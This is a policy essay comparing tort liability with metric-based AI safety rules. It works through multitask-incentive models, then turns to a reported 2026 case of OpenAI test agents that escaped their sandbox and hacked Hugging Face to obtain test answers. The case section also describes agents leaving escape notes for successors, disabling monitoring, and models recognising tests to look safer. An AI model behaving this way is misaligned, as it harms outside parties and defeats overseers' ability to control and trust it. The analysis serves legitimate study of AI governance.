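# Tort liability compared with metric-based rules for AI safety

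## The claim that liability rewards every part of safety

Tort liability is the legal duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others. Victims enforce it ex post, by suing after the harm has happened, as when a patient sues the maker of a drug. A court that sides with the victim orders the defendant to pay compensatory damages, money that covers the loss. Safety regulation mostly works ex ante, before anyone is harmed, and much of it takes the form of metric-based rules, which tie duties, rewards or penalties to a measured indicator. For artificial intelligence (AI), the indicator might be a model's score on a safety test, the amount of computation used to train it, or a count of casualties above which the law treats an accident as a catastrophe.

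The choice between liability and metric-based rules matters because most of what makes a product safe has no metric. An AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and report the refusal rate. It can also secure the machines on which it tests the model, monitor the model after release, hire more careful people, or delay the release by three months. If a rule rewards only the refusal rate, managers have a reason to move staff and money towards refusals and away from other safety work, a shift called multitask distortion. Liability seems to avoid this. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes saves money whenever it prevents harm, by whatever means, and no official has to list or measure those means. Liability would then be a complete-outcome incentive, one that depends on the whole result society cares about, here total harm, instead of on selected indicators of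 it.

Versions of this claim are well over a century old. In 1868 the House of Lords held a reservoir's owner liable, though he was not at fault, after the water burst through an abandoned shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Oliver Wendell Holmes offered a reason for such liability in 1881. Because a trial can examine precautions only in limited detail, the safest way to secure care may be to "throw the risk upon the person who decides what precautions shall be taken". *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Steven Shavell, 2018) cites the remark as an early version of an argument that Shavell has spent much of his career making precise.

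The reservoir's owner lost under strict liability, which makes defendants liable for harm they cause, no matter how careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand. Both must pay even if they took reasonable precautions. Under negligence, they would pay only if they took less than reasonable care.

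Negligence governs most accidents. American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Shavell shows that courts read "common" broadly. Operating a dam and spraying pesticides have both counted as common, and a single gas company's pipelines can count because they run throughout a town. An AI service used by a large share of the population could escape strict liability on the same ground, although product liability has its own rules and does not require that the activity be uncommon. Shavell found no such requirement in other countries and thinks American law should drop it. Until it does, AI developers may seldom face strict liability, the kind of liability with the best theoretical claim to rewarding every part of safety.

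### What a reward on one task does to the others

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the standard model of multitask distortion. They began with the debate over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, but critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics' position can follow from ordinary assumptions.

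When an employee has several tasks and limited attention, a bonus on one task draws attention away from the others, because time spent on them is time not spent earning the bonus. If the employer cannot measure the other tasks, the only way to protect them is to shrink the bonus, sometimes to zero. The paper's example is a homeowner who could pay a builder extra for finishing on time. If courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice matter a great deal and nobody can measure them, the best contract in the model is a fixed price with no bonus, even when the builder does not mind risk.

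Multitask distortion can happen without cheating or a bad measure, because even a perfectly accurate score on one part of safety draws effort away from the parts without a score. Cheating is a separate problem. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and altered the car's performance while the test ran, and adds that AI models can adapt to a test without any engineer telling them to. Better tests can partly address cheating, but they don't prevent multitask distortion. The same article cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that far more resources go into evaluating systems before release than into monitoring how they perform afterwards. The multitask model predicts this pattern, though it has other possible causes, such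 as the difficulty of monitoring a system in use.

In symbols, an agent chooses a measured effort e₁ and an unmeasured effort e₂ at a private cost C(e₁, e₂). The employer receives a benefit B(e₁, e₂) but sees only a signal x, which equals e₁ plus noise, and pays a wage αx + β, where α is the reward per unit of measured performance. An agent who puts some effort into every task raises each effort until the reward for one more unit equals the cost of one more unit:

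αᵢ = Cᵢ for each task i,

where Cᵢ is the marginal cost of effort i. The result then turns on C₁₂, the amount by which a little more of one effort raises the marginal cost of the other. If C₁₂ is positive the efforts are substitutes, as when the same engineers must do both jobs. If it is negative they are complements, as when a tool built for one job makes the other easier. With no noise in the signal, the best reward on the measured task is

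α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from one more unit of each effort, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of e₂ rises. The subtracted term is the value of the unmeasured effort that the reward displaces. Noise lowers the best reward further when the agent dislikes risk. If the efforts are complementary, the term is added instead, because rewarding the measured task also increases the unmeasured effort.

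### A worked example

An invented developer shows how large the effect can be. Let e₁ be work that raises the score on a published safety test, and e₂ all the safety work that no test captures. The cost of the two together is

C = ½e₁² + ½e₂² + γe₁e₂, with γ = 0.5,

so the efforts are substitutes. Society gains 4 from each unit of e₁ and 6 from each unit of e₂, before subtracting the cost. The firm already gains 2 from each unit of either effort, because customers pay more for a product that works. The rest, 2 per unit of e₁ and 4 per unit of e₂, is harm that outsiders no longer suffer.

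With no rule at all, the firm raises each effort until its own gain of 2 equals the marginal cost:

2 = e₁ + 0.5e₂
2 = e₂ + 0.5e₁

The two equations mirror each other, so the efforts are equal, and e₁ = e₂ = 2 / 1.5 = 1.33.

Now a regulator pays the firm 2 for each unit of e₁. The firm's gain from measured effort rises to 4:

4 = e₁ + 0.5e₂
2 = e₂ + 0.5e₁

The lower equation gives e₂ = 2 − 0.5e₁. Substituting this into the upper equation gives 4 = 0.75e₁ + 1, so e₁ = 4 and e₂ = 0, which means the firm triples its work on the test and stops doing the rest.

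Under liability for all harm there is no reward for the score, and the firm pays for whatever outsiders suffer. Each unit of e₁ cuts the expected bill by 2 and each unit of e₂ cuts it by 4. Adding the 2 that customers already pay gives

4 = e₁ + 0.5e₂
6 = e₂ + 0.5e₁

Here e₂ = 6 − 0.5e₁, so 4 = 0.75e₁ + 3, which gives e₁ = 1.33 and e₂ = 5.33. The firm now has the same gains and costs as society, so no other pair of efforts would be better for society.

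| Rule | e₁ | e₂ | Social value, 4e₁ + 6e₂ | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.33 | 1.33 | 13.33 | 2.67 | 10.67 |
| Reward of 2 on e₁ | 4 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Liability for all harm | 1.33 | 5.33 | 37.33 | 18.67 | 18.67 |

The reward leaves society worse off than no rule, and a smaller reward would not fix this. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, where B₁ and B₂ are the gains to outsiders, the best reward here is 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. Liability leaves e₁ the same as with no rule, so an official who watched only the test score would conclude that liability had achieved nothing.

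These numbers favour liability, largely because of the value chosen for γ. If γ is zero, so that neither effort interferes with the other, the same reward on e₁ raises net value from 16 to 18. Liability still does better, at 26, but the metric-based rule is then a decent second best instead of a mistake. It is an empirical question whether AI developers' efforts are closer to γ = 0.5 or to zero, or are complements.

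Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss ownership, which resembles liability. An employee who uses the firm's equipment has little reason to look after it, so the firm keeps any bonus for output small. An independent contractor who owns the equipment bears its wear and tear, and so can safely be given strong rewards for output. They cite fast food, where franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of sales while managers of company-owned outlets typically get no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Liability similarly makes a developer bear the cost of the harm it causes.

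### The precautions a court can see

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the field, states the legal version of the argument with one formula. A firm spends x on care, an accident happens with probability p(x), and the accident does harm h. The social goal is to minimise x + p(x)h. A strictly liable firm pays x for care and h whenever an accident happens, so it minimises the same total when it minimises its expected costs. The result still holds when x is a list of precautions. Once a court has settled who caused the harm, it needs to know only the size of the harm, not what precautions existed, what they cost or which ones the firm took.

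A firm facing liability buys only the precautions that reduce expected harm by more than they cost, as it should. In Shavell's 2018 article, a blasting company puts up a $1,000 safety barrier because it cuts expected harm by $5,000. A second $1,000 barrier would cut expected harm by only $500, so the company prefers to risk paying damages.

Negligence can reach the same result if courts set the standard of care at the right level and determine whether the defendant met it. To do that, they must know the harm and the costs and benefits of each precaution, and there will be some precautions they cannot judge. Courts leave those out of the standard, so negligence gives no reason to take them. Shavell gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under strict liability, the firm might replace the crane because it would pay for any accident. Under negligence, it might keep the crane,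 knowing that a victim would struggle to prove a clear need for a newer one. Similarly, a court cannot find out how often a driver checked the mirrors.

So negligence has much in common with a metric-based rule. Suppose a court in the worked example can observe only e₁. If it asks for 1.33, the firm complies without changing anything, owes nothing afterwards, and net value stays at 10.67. If the court is impressed by test scores and asks for 4, a firm that finds compliance cheaper than liability does 4 units of e₁ and none of e₂, as it did for the reward.

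Negligence also leaves out how much of a risky activity a firm undertakes. A careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that happen despite its care, so negligence gives it no reason to do less. Under strict liability it pays for those accidents too. This gap in negligence may be the larger one for AI. *The case for AI liability* (Weil 2025) notes that a court hearing a road accident case asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask whether AI developers used well-established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built the system at all. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues that only strict liability rewards a developer for finding a safety measure that nobody has yet established. That seems right, and it matters more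 in AI than in blasting because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe.

When a technology is new, the incentives from negligence liability are erratic as well as incomplete. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, model a firm that has to guess what standard a court will later apply. Extra care makes accidents less costly and improves the odds that a court will find the firm careful enough. The firm may take too little care because the chance of escaping blame weakens the first benefit, or too much because of the second. Kolstad and his coauthors gave genetic engineering as an example of a field where the standard is very uncertain, and AI would be an equally good example today.

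### What has to go right

The figure of 18.67 depends on assumptions that no legal system fully meets: victims sue over every harm and prove who caused it, courts value the loss correctly, the firm pays the full award, and its managers foresee all of this when they choose their precautions.

Victims do not sue over every harm, because suing costs money. Shavell's survey gives an extreme example in which an accident is certain to happen and does harm of 100. A precaution costing 1 would cut its probability to 1 per cent, but a lawsuit would cost the victim 200. No victim sues, so no firm takes the precaution, and society loses 100. If victims did sue, the firm would take the precaution and the total cost, including lawsuits, would average 4. Many small harms spread over many people also go unchallenged because suing would cost each victim more than the harm. Other harms never become claims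 at all. *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) lists AI-generated misinformation, election interference, and the danger a developer creates by publishing details that help rivals catch up and so push everyone to hurry.

Proof is a problem even for victims who sue. Shavell explicitly sets causation aside when he says that courts need to know only the harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and because model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. The lawsuits over deaths that followed conversations with chatbots most directly test the assumption that courts need to know only the harm.

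Courts misvalue losses that have no market price. Shavell notes that they tend to base damages for a death on the earnings the person would have had, so awards for children and old people are low. Such an award may meet the family's financial needs but still be far too small to deter. He proposes a fine, paid to the state, on top of the damages.

A firm cannot pay more than it has. Texas oil drillers are the best-documented case of firms whose assets and insurance fall short of the damages they could owe, while in nuclear power the law itself caps liability. Weil proposes punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation, to get around the same limit for catastrophes.

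Liability changes a firm's behaviour through the damages the firm expects to pay, so a firm that underestimates a risk will also underestimate those damages. This need for foresight is easy to overlook because economic models usually assume that firms have it. BP is an uncomfortable example because it had already paid for the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion when the Deepwater Horizon blew out in 2010.

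In the worked example, the effect of these gaps depends less on their size than on whether they fall evenly on e₁ and e₂. Suppose victims successfully sue over half of all harm, chosen at random. The firm's gains per unit become 3 and 4, it chooses e₁ = 1.33 and e₂ = 3.33, and net value is 16.67, about a tenth less than under full liability. Suppose instead that victims recover everything that e₁ would have prevented and nothing that e₂ would have prevented. Liability then works like the metric-based rule, with provable harm as the metric. The gains per unit are 4 and 2, the firm chooses e₁ = 4 and e₂ = 0, and net value is 8.

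The uneven case looks more realistic for AI. A victim can sue over a defective answer that cost a known sum of money, but nobody can collect for a catastrophe that ruins the defendant or the courts. Near the end of the 2024 essay, Weil concedes that the cheapest ways of reducing ordinary, compensable harm might do little to prevent catastrophic harm, but sees no strong reason to expect this. The multitask model provides a reason whenever the two kinds of safety work compete for the same people.

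The claim also depends on two conditions that get less attention. First, the firm that pays for harm must be the one that can prevent it, but in AI one company often builds a general model and others adapt it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines what happens when the law makes the model provider liable too. The added liability raises safety spending directly, but it also cuts every firm's profits and so the money available for safety, and either effect can be larger. In one case, the provider charges downstream firms higher access fees and safety investment doesn't change. Second, the benefits of safety work must go to the developer that does it, but liability rewards a developer only for preventing harm it would cause itself. A safety technique that rivals can copy prevents their harm too, and the inventor gets none of that saving. Weil therefore wants prizes and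 public subsidies for safety research alongside liability.

Full compensation removes a victim's reason to be careful, so courts usually reduce or refuse damages when the victim was careless. Shavell proved that, even then, no liability rule based only on how careful the two sides were can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of care and the right amount of activity. The claim that liability rewards every part of safety must therefore be limited to the parts within the injurer's control.

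### Paying for luck

Under liability, the amount a firm pays depends on luck as well as on its choices. Shavell describes a release of pollution with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. A tax equal to the expected harm would cost the polluter $10,000 for every release. Under liability, the polluter would have a 99 per cent chance of paying nothing and a 1 per cent chance of paying $1 million, so one firm could pay nothing while another that took identical precautions paid $1 million. Measured indicators are popular partly because they track conduct more steadily than accidents do.

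In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, ownership exposes an independent contractor to risk, and as that risk grows, the value of handing everything to the contractor falls without limit. Shavell reaches a similar conclusion for torts. If injurers dislike risk and cannot insure, the best level of damages is below the harm, because a small cut in damages meaningfully reduces their risk but barely weakens their incentives. A large company with many shareholders should mind risk less than a sole trader, so this objection to full liability applies less to the biggest AI developers than to a start-up.

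Insurance is the usual remedy. If the insurer can observe how careful the firm is, it sets a premium equal to the expected harm. The firm then takes the right amount of care to lower its premium, and nobody bears much risk. If the insurer cannot observe the firm's care, it sells partial cover and leaves the firm with part of the loss. But an insurer that can observe only some precautions has the same problem as the regulator. If the developer in the worked example has full cover at a premium that falls by 2 for each unit of e₁ and does not depend on e₂, it will choose e₁ = 4 and e₂ = 0.

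### Liability and regulation together

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) bases the choice between liability and regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

A firm tends to know its own hazards better than an official does, which is usually a reason to prefer liability. Regulation can be better when the danger takes research to detect, or when victims cannot tell that anything is hurting them, as with an invisible carcinogen. It is also better when a firm might be unable to pay for the harm or might never be sued, since an official can enforce a rule before anyone is hurt. Liability saves money when accidents are rare, because the courts have nothing to do until harm occurs. But lawsuits are expensive, and several estimates in Shavell's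 2005 survey put the cost of the system at a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim. On these grounds he thought existing practice broadly sensible, with ordinary accidents left mainly to liability and serious hazards to health and the environment under direct regulation as well as liability. Frontier AI does not fit neatly into either group, because its developers know far more than any regulator, which is a reason for liability, but could do more harm than they could pay for, which is a reason for regulation.

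A formal model, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows why the answer is usually both. Firms differ in the harm h that they might cause. Each firm knows its own h, while the regulator knows only the spread across firms and must set one standard for all. Used alone, the best standard suits the average firm. It asks too much of the safer firms and too little of the more dangerous ones. Liability used alone adjusts to each firm, but victims sue only with probability q and a firm can pay no more than its assets y, so it chooses care x to minimise

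x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

and takes too little. Put the two together and each firm takes whichever is greater, the care the standard demands or the care its expected damages justify. The more dangerous firms go beyond the standard of their own accord. The regulator can therefore set it lower than it would if regulation stood alone, which spares the safer firms some pointless expense.

Using liability and a standard together works better than using either alone, except at two extremes. If victims always sue and firms can always pay, liability alone is best and the right standard is zero. If suits are very unlikely or firms' assets are very small, no firm does more than the standard requires, and liability adds nothing. Kolstad and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering uncertainty about the negligence standard, and they also recommend setting the ex ante standard below the level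 that would be right if it were used alone. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, later found much the same for taxes on risk, concluding that liability should be used fully and the tax should make up for injurers who escape suit.

A low standard can do harm, however. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and specialists who adapt it to particular uses. A weak minimum that binds only the specialists can leave the final product less safe than it would be with no rule, because it lets the general developer cut its own costs. Safety is a single number in that model, so the harm comes from how the firms divide the burden and not from multitask distortion.

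Shavell's 1983 model also treats care as a single number, which is the main reason for caution in applying it to AI. In his model, a standard can only increase what firms do, but when efforts compete, it can also reduce some of them. The developer whose victims sue over half of all harm chooses 1.33 units of measured effort and 3.33 of unmeasured effort, for a net value of 16.67. If regulators add a standard requiring 4 units of measured effort, the firm complies but cuts its unmeasured effort to 2, and net value falls to 14. That is still much better than the 8 produced by the metric-based reward alone, so liability preserves a good part of the unmeasured work. Shavell's model cannot represent the loss from adding the standard, because it occurs only when efforts compete. If they did not (γ = 0), the standard would have raised net value.

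Hospitals are a good place to look for this effect because many work under both quality scores and malpractice law. Some recent AI bills would instead offer a safe harbour, which protects developers from liability if they meet a stated standard. In the worked example, a developer that receives full protection for 4 units of measured effort would supply those 4 units and nothing more.

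## The OpenAI break-in of July 2026 under California's AI law and in court

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. The agents escaped from their test environment and hacked another company. California's existing law on dangerous AI incidents did not require OpenAI to report this one, but in November the state sued OpenAI under broader laws that apply to any business. Few events allow such a direct comparison between a metric-based rule and a lawsuit.

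### What California's law counts

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

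SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model may be dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer chooses what to promise on each subject. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must send summaries of any assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

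A risk counts as catastrophic only if a model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model that nobody is meaningfully overseeing; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

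Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a death or injury results.
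- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing a death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

The reports are confidential, and the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027. A large developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of any such company's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can bring the case. Before the law took effect, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance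 and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 is partly a metric-based rule. Computing power and revenue determine whether a company has any duties under it, and deaths, injuries or dollar losses determine whether most accidents are reportable. Other parts of the law call for judgement, such as its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

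The European Union's AI Act also sets a threshold for training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, although the provider can contest the presumption. Providers of such models must report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines serious incidents more broadly than California does, including serious harm to property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A leak of personal data might count as such a breach. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during that stage in at least some of the cases that have since come to light.

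### The break-in

OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking ability. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure this ability accurately. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to their test. According to OpenAI, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers.

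California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that it lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

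In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general listed several warning signs from before the break-in that the press had reported. One agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. In earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected. People familiar with the company's practices said it often ran several evaluations at once, at high speed, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop running this kind of test until it could do so safely.

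The test that went wrong was itself safety work. SB 53 calls for large developers to assess whether their models have dangerous capabilities, and a hacking evaluation is an obvious way to do it. The evaluation produces a number that the company can publish, but monitoring the test and making sure the sandbox holds do not. If OpenAI put more effort into running tests than into containing them, that is what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. But the evidence does not show that SB 53 caused any such imbalance. The law's penalties are small, OpenAI had its own reasons to measure how well its models could hack, and a company in a hurry might have neglected containment even without the law.

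The agents' behaviour is a clearer example of multitask distortion, because they were trying to raise a score that did not reflect what happened to Hugging Face.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so three of SB 53's four kinds of incident did not apply. Only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, requires neither injury nor damage.

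The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exclusion does not expressly cover it, although KQED reported that it did. OpenAI has two better arguments. Breaking out of a sandbox is not necessarily deception, and an attack on one company's servers may not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A determined attorney general could dispute both points, perhaps by citing the notes that one agent left for its successors. Still, a company is unlikely to report promptly when its duty to do so depends on such a fine reading of four lines of statute.

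California's legislators had foreseen this type of accident. The law's opening findings mention loss of control, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The July agents did both, but their attack was too small to trigger the law's reporting duty.

A lower threshold would close this particular gap. The state could, for example, require developers to report every unauthorised entry by a model into someone else's computers. But the law's annual review may not lead to this change. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but it is not required to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

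The timing of the report is a harder problem. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI did not discover this one by itself. A company that monitors its tests closely will discover and report more incidents, and attract more attention from regulators, than one that monitors less. The reporting duty therefore slightly discourages monitoring, a part of safety that SB 53 does little to reward.

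The public learned about the break-in because the victim was a technology company that noticed it and chose to disclose it. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival AI developer, were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, though others may have had failures they didn't disclose. Even if the break-in had met the definition, OpenAI would only have had to report it confidentially to a state office.

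### The February dispute over a proxy test

OpenAI had already been accused of breaking SB 53. In early February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the framework it publishes.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the "high" rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI seemed to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.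 It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it had relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement.

OpenAI therefore used a proxy it had chosen to judge whether it had complied with its own rule. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the rule was unambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

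Five months later, agents running on newer OpenAI models kept up an attack for two and a half days. This suggests that a developer should hesitate to leave out safeguards on the basis of a low autonomy score, because the next model may need them within months. It does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was a different model.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it holds each one to its own framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that the law basically requires a developer to adopt a voluntary plan of its choice and be honest about it. KQED cited an index by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits. Competition is probably the main reason, since the law is weak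 and new. But SB 53 does nothing to discourage a company from rewriting its framework, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent that looks for the answers to its test has, in some sense, recognised that it is being tested. The July break-in was an extreme case of behaviour that researchers had already observed in less extreme forms. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

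This is a worse problem for a regulator than the random measurement error in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which averages out over many measurements. An AI model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test shifts every measurement in the same direction, so running more tests of the same kind does not remove the bias.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80 per cent of tests. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2 per cent. If the next version is no safer but recognises 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.5 per cent, and the model will look four times safer to the regulator. A rule that rewarded the lower rate would reward the model's skill at spotting tests, even if nobody at the company had intended to cheat.

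A test can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that believes it is only in a test may behave more recklessly than it would in real use. Either way, the score is a poor guide to behaviour outside the test. OpenAI's agents were in a test, but they broke into a real company's computers.

A model cannot distort some of SB 53's metrics, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it or how many people an accident killed. But training compute is a crude indicator of danger, and deaths can be counted only after they happen. Test results contain more information about how a model behaves, but a capable model can distort them. The risk assessments that developers must publish under SB 53 rely heavily on such tests, as did OpenAI's judgement about GPT-5.3-Codex.

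Monitoring real use should help, but it has a similar weakness. California's suit cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A month later, the company published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

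Strict liability avoids the problem, since a developer would owe the same damages whether or not its model had recognised that it was being tested. Negligence avoids it only in part, because a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care will probably want to see the developer's test results and may be reassured by them.

### California's suit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and blames the attack on human decisions. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight in an environment with flaws the models could exploit, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs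 that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

In its complaint, the state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which means an interference with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share. It also claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. For the second claim, the state relies largely on OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. The state says these assurances misled customers and the public.

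The complaint includes victims other than Hugging Face. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other incidents, which involved the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation, and Australian government websites from which agents took data. In one case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys.

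These allegations cover much that falls outside SB 53's definition of an incident, including the design of the sandbox, the monitoring of tests, the response to early warnings, the pace of development and the honesty of public statements. The state did not have to wait for 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage to sue. It could also combine many small incidents into one account of the company's behavior, whereas SB 53 requires each incident to be serious enough by itself. One of SB 53's final sections preserves duties under other laws, so complying with it does not protect a developer from a suit like this one.

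The complaint still falls well short of a complete-outcome incentive. It mainly accuses OpenAI of lacking safeguards it should have had. That is much closer to negligence than to strict liability, so the suit can reach only the precautions that the state can identify and prove OpenAI should have taken. The state depends on OpenAI for evidence, and the attorney general complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

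Liability for misleading statements also gives developers a reason to say less about their safety measures. OpenAI is exposed partly because it told the public that its tests were secure. A developer that had equally poor sandboxes but said nothing about them would have been harder to sue for deception. SB 53 can correct for this because it requires large developers to publish a framework and bans them from misleading the public about it. If its reporting threshold had been lower, California would also have had a record of OpenAI's earlier incidents before the attack on Hugging Face, without needing subpoenas. Liability and the metric-based rule are complements in that respect, as Shavell's work on combining liability and regulation would suggest, although for a different reason from the one in his model.

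OpenAI has so far argued that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the break-in the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office.

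Other developers have had similar failures and are also facing litigation. Four days before California sued, several advocacy groups filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. That suit uses the same unfair competition law and cites incidents such as a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. A problem is no less dangerous when a whole industry shares it, but this may help a defendant in a negligence case, because courts often compare a company's precautions with its competitors'.

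By late August, well before either suit was filed, OpenAI had announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring, so neither suit can have caused those changes. The threat of legal action may have contributed, since 15 attorneys general had warned OpenAI on 3 August that they intended to take all necessary steps. Embarrassment may have been enough to prompt the changes. OpenAI also had reason to fear its own agents, which had compromised parts of its research systems.

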